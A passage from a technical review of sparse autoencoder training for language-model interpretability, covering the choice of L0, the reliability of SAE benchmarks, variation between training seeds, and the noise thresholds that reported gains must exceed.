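Take two concepts with perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. Concept A occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with B on 10%, always at strength 1. Only one latent may fire, and its direction is w = cos θ · a + sin θ · b. If its value is w·x, the average squared error over these tokens' share of the data is

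```
0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)
```

A latent that represents only A has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. The error is lowest at θ ≈ 17°, where it is about 0.07, or 30% lower, but the latent's direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with B. If two latents could fire, separate latents for A and B would give zero error, so mixing would not help.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic activations with five directions, two of them active on average. When they started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, its latents moved away from the correct directions. Latents for concepts that often occurred with another concept absorbed part of that concept's direction. When two concepts rarely occurred together, each latent took on a negative component of the other concept's direction.

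In the larger experiment, where the true L0 was 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct SAE. Training at an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Training at an L0 of 18, which was too high, also produced mixed latents, but many remained correct.

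They propose a test for real activations, where the true L0 is unknown:

1. Subtract b_pre from each activation in a batch of B tokens.
2. Take its dot product with every decoder column.
3. Sort all B × n results from largest to smallest.
4. Read off the value at position B × m, with m around n/2 for SAEs on language models.

If each latent represents one concept, most columns should be nearly perpendicular to a typical activation, so this value should be low. In the toy experiments, the value was lowest at the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, near the L0 where sparse probing worked best. Like the decoder-similarity measure, the test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at choosing an exact value, and it requires training SAEs at several L0 values.

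No one seems to have replied directly to this argument, but other results complicate its advice. Karvonen and colleagues found in *SAEBench* that an L0 of 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. A lower L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while a higher L0 improved reconstruction and scores on some tests of whether latents separate concepts.

The toy SAEs also have one latent for every concept, which a language-model SAE probably never has. In *SynthSAEBench*, the SAEs have only 4,096 latents for data with 16,384 directions and a true L0 of 34, and an L0 of 25 worked well for most of them. An SAE that lacks latents for some active concepts should need fewer active latents, so the right L0 probably depends on n as well as on the language model.

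### How benchmarks judge recipes

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with seven architectures, three sizes and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, p-annealing and ReLU. When L0 was between 100 and 500, most of the differences were small.

The other measures gave different rankings. In the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although their reconstruction was worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK. P-annealing did worse than Gated SAEs on loss recovered but better on feature absorption, which occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, yet the largest ones gave the best single-latent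 probing results at an L0 above 200.

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally raised loss recovered and automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can describe when a latent fires. Feature absorption got worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Every size was trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger SAEs may have been further from convergence. In 16,000-latent SAEs, many scores had reached most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens, so a short run may be enough for a rough comparison of small SAEs.

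*SynthSAEBench* avoids one weakness of these tests because its true directions are known. Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents, with an F1 score of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time from the remaining error, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. With the same directions packed into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose and their F1 score fell. Their more flexible way of choosing latents helped them fit overlaps between directions without finding the directions.

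Even the best SAE scored well below logistic regression trained with labels, which reached an F1 score of 0.974. The synthetic activations are sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so tests on them can expose a weak recipe but can't show that a good one will work on a language model. In the comparison by Vafaii and colleagues on this benchmark, a better recipe improved JumpReLU by far more than the gap between JumpReLU and BatchTopK, so an untuned baseline can make a new architecture look much better than it is.

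Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the synthetic data to check three of the tests in *SAEBench*, which he had co-written. He trained 35 SAEs and added a perfect one built from the true directions. Spurious correlation removal, at its usual setting, scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how well the latents matched the true directions. Sparse probing scores did much better, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9.

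On real activations, an SAE's scores on both unreliable tests could fall as it trained, and Chanin advises researchers not to use either test. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, but they also led on sparse probing and the synthetic benchmark. It weakens the case for whitening more, since whitening's largest reported gain was on one of these tests, targeted probe perturbation.

### Variation between repeat runs

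Two runs of the same recipe can reconstruct equally well but learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one-to-one and called a pair shared if its encoder rows and its decoder columns each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were shared with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

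They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were interpretable, so a single run leaves out concepts that another run would learn. The share of latents in common fell when they increased n or k and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

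Using the same random seed can also affect comparisons between SAEs from different layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Some of the similarity researchers find between latents at neighbouring layers may come from the shared seed.

Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with three seeds at each k and counted a latent as stable if both other SAEs had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After 1 billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Many latents at k = 256 were inactive, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder rows to match. Stability rose sharply with training at the two lower values of k, which is a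 reason not to judge individual latents from short runs.

Training several SAEs to check stability takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tried to predict it from one run, using a classifier with six statistics. They scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a stable latent above an unstable one, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.869 at k = 64, while firing frequency alone scored 0.610. The best single statistic, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours, scored 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, though the researchers had expected every run to find the isolated directions.

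Six of Li's eight runs had different starting weights, and the other two had the same starting weights but received the activations in a different order. Across all eight, the unexplained variance ranged only from 0.1090 to 0.1094 at one layer and from 0.155 to 0.156 at the next. But only 20% of decoder columns from one seed corresponded to a single column from another. The rest corresponded to a combination of columns or had no good fit.

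Li then tried to rebuild one run's attribution graph from another's. An attribution graph estimates how each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. Between seeds, the reconstruction score was 0.85 (1 is exact) when every latent in the other run was available, and it fell by 0.38 when only that run's active latents were. For the two runs that differed only in data order, it fell by 0.34. There was only one such pair, but the result suggests that fixing the seed doesn't make the latents reproducible if the data order changes.

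These differences matter less for reconstruction than for studies of individual latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that the latents recurring across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. Each unstable latent has little effect, but groups of them can cover the same few dimensions in every run, with each run dividing those dimensions up differently.

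### How large a gain must be

Chanin first measured the noise in the tests themselves. He evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated the smallest difference that would be reliable between two single scores, at 95% confidence:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, best latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
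| Sparse probing, best latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Training adds more variation. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE configurations that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish the four configurations with confidence. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and one tested whether researchers can change one fact about an entity without changing others. On several of the remaining measures, a different configuration scored best with each seed.

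If s is the standard deviation between training runs, and a researcher trains R runs of each recipe, the average scores have to differ by about

```
t · s · √(2/R)
```

where t comes from the t-distribution with 2(R − 1) degrees of freedom. That is 2.3 s for three runs of each recipe, 1.5 s for five and 0.9 s for ten.

Comparing recipes on reconstruction error takes the fewest runs. The ranges in Li's eight runs imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of the error, so a difference of about 0.4% to 0.8% between two single runs is probably real. The 1% change that Conerly and colleagues look for is slightly larger, although they measure the total loss of a different kind of SAE on other models. The estimate from Li's runs covers one configuration on a small language model, tested on only 512 positions.

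By these standards, the 0.141 gain in sparse probing from Naihin and Stambler's cosine encoder is far larger than the noise in either version of the test. Whitening's gain of 0.055 is also larger than the evaluation noise. In Vafaii and colleagues' Gemma tests, BeFOND's 0.015 lead over Matryoshka BatchTopK exceeds the 0.004 threshold for the version with 113 datasets, but that threshold doesn't include differences between training runs. Few of the small gains reported for SAE recipes are based on as many runs as the 15 per method that Wang and colleagues used.
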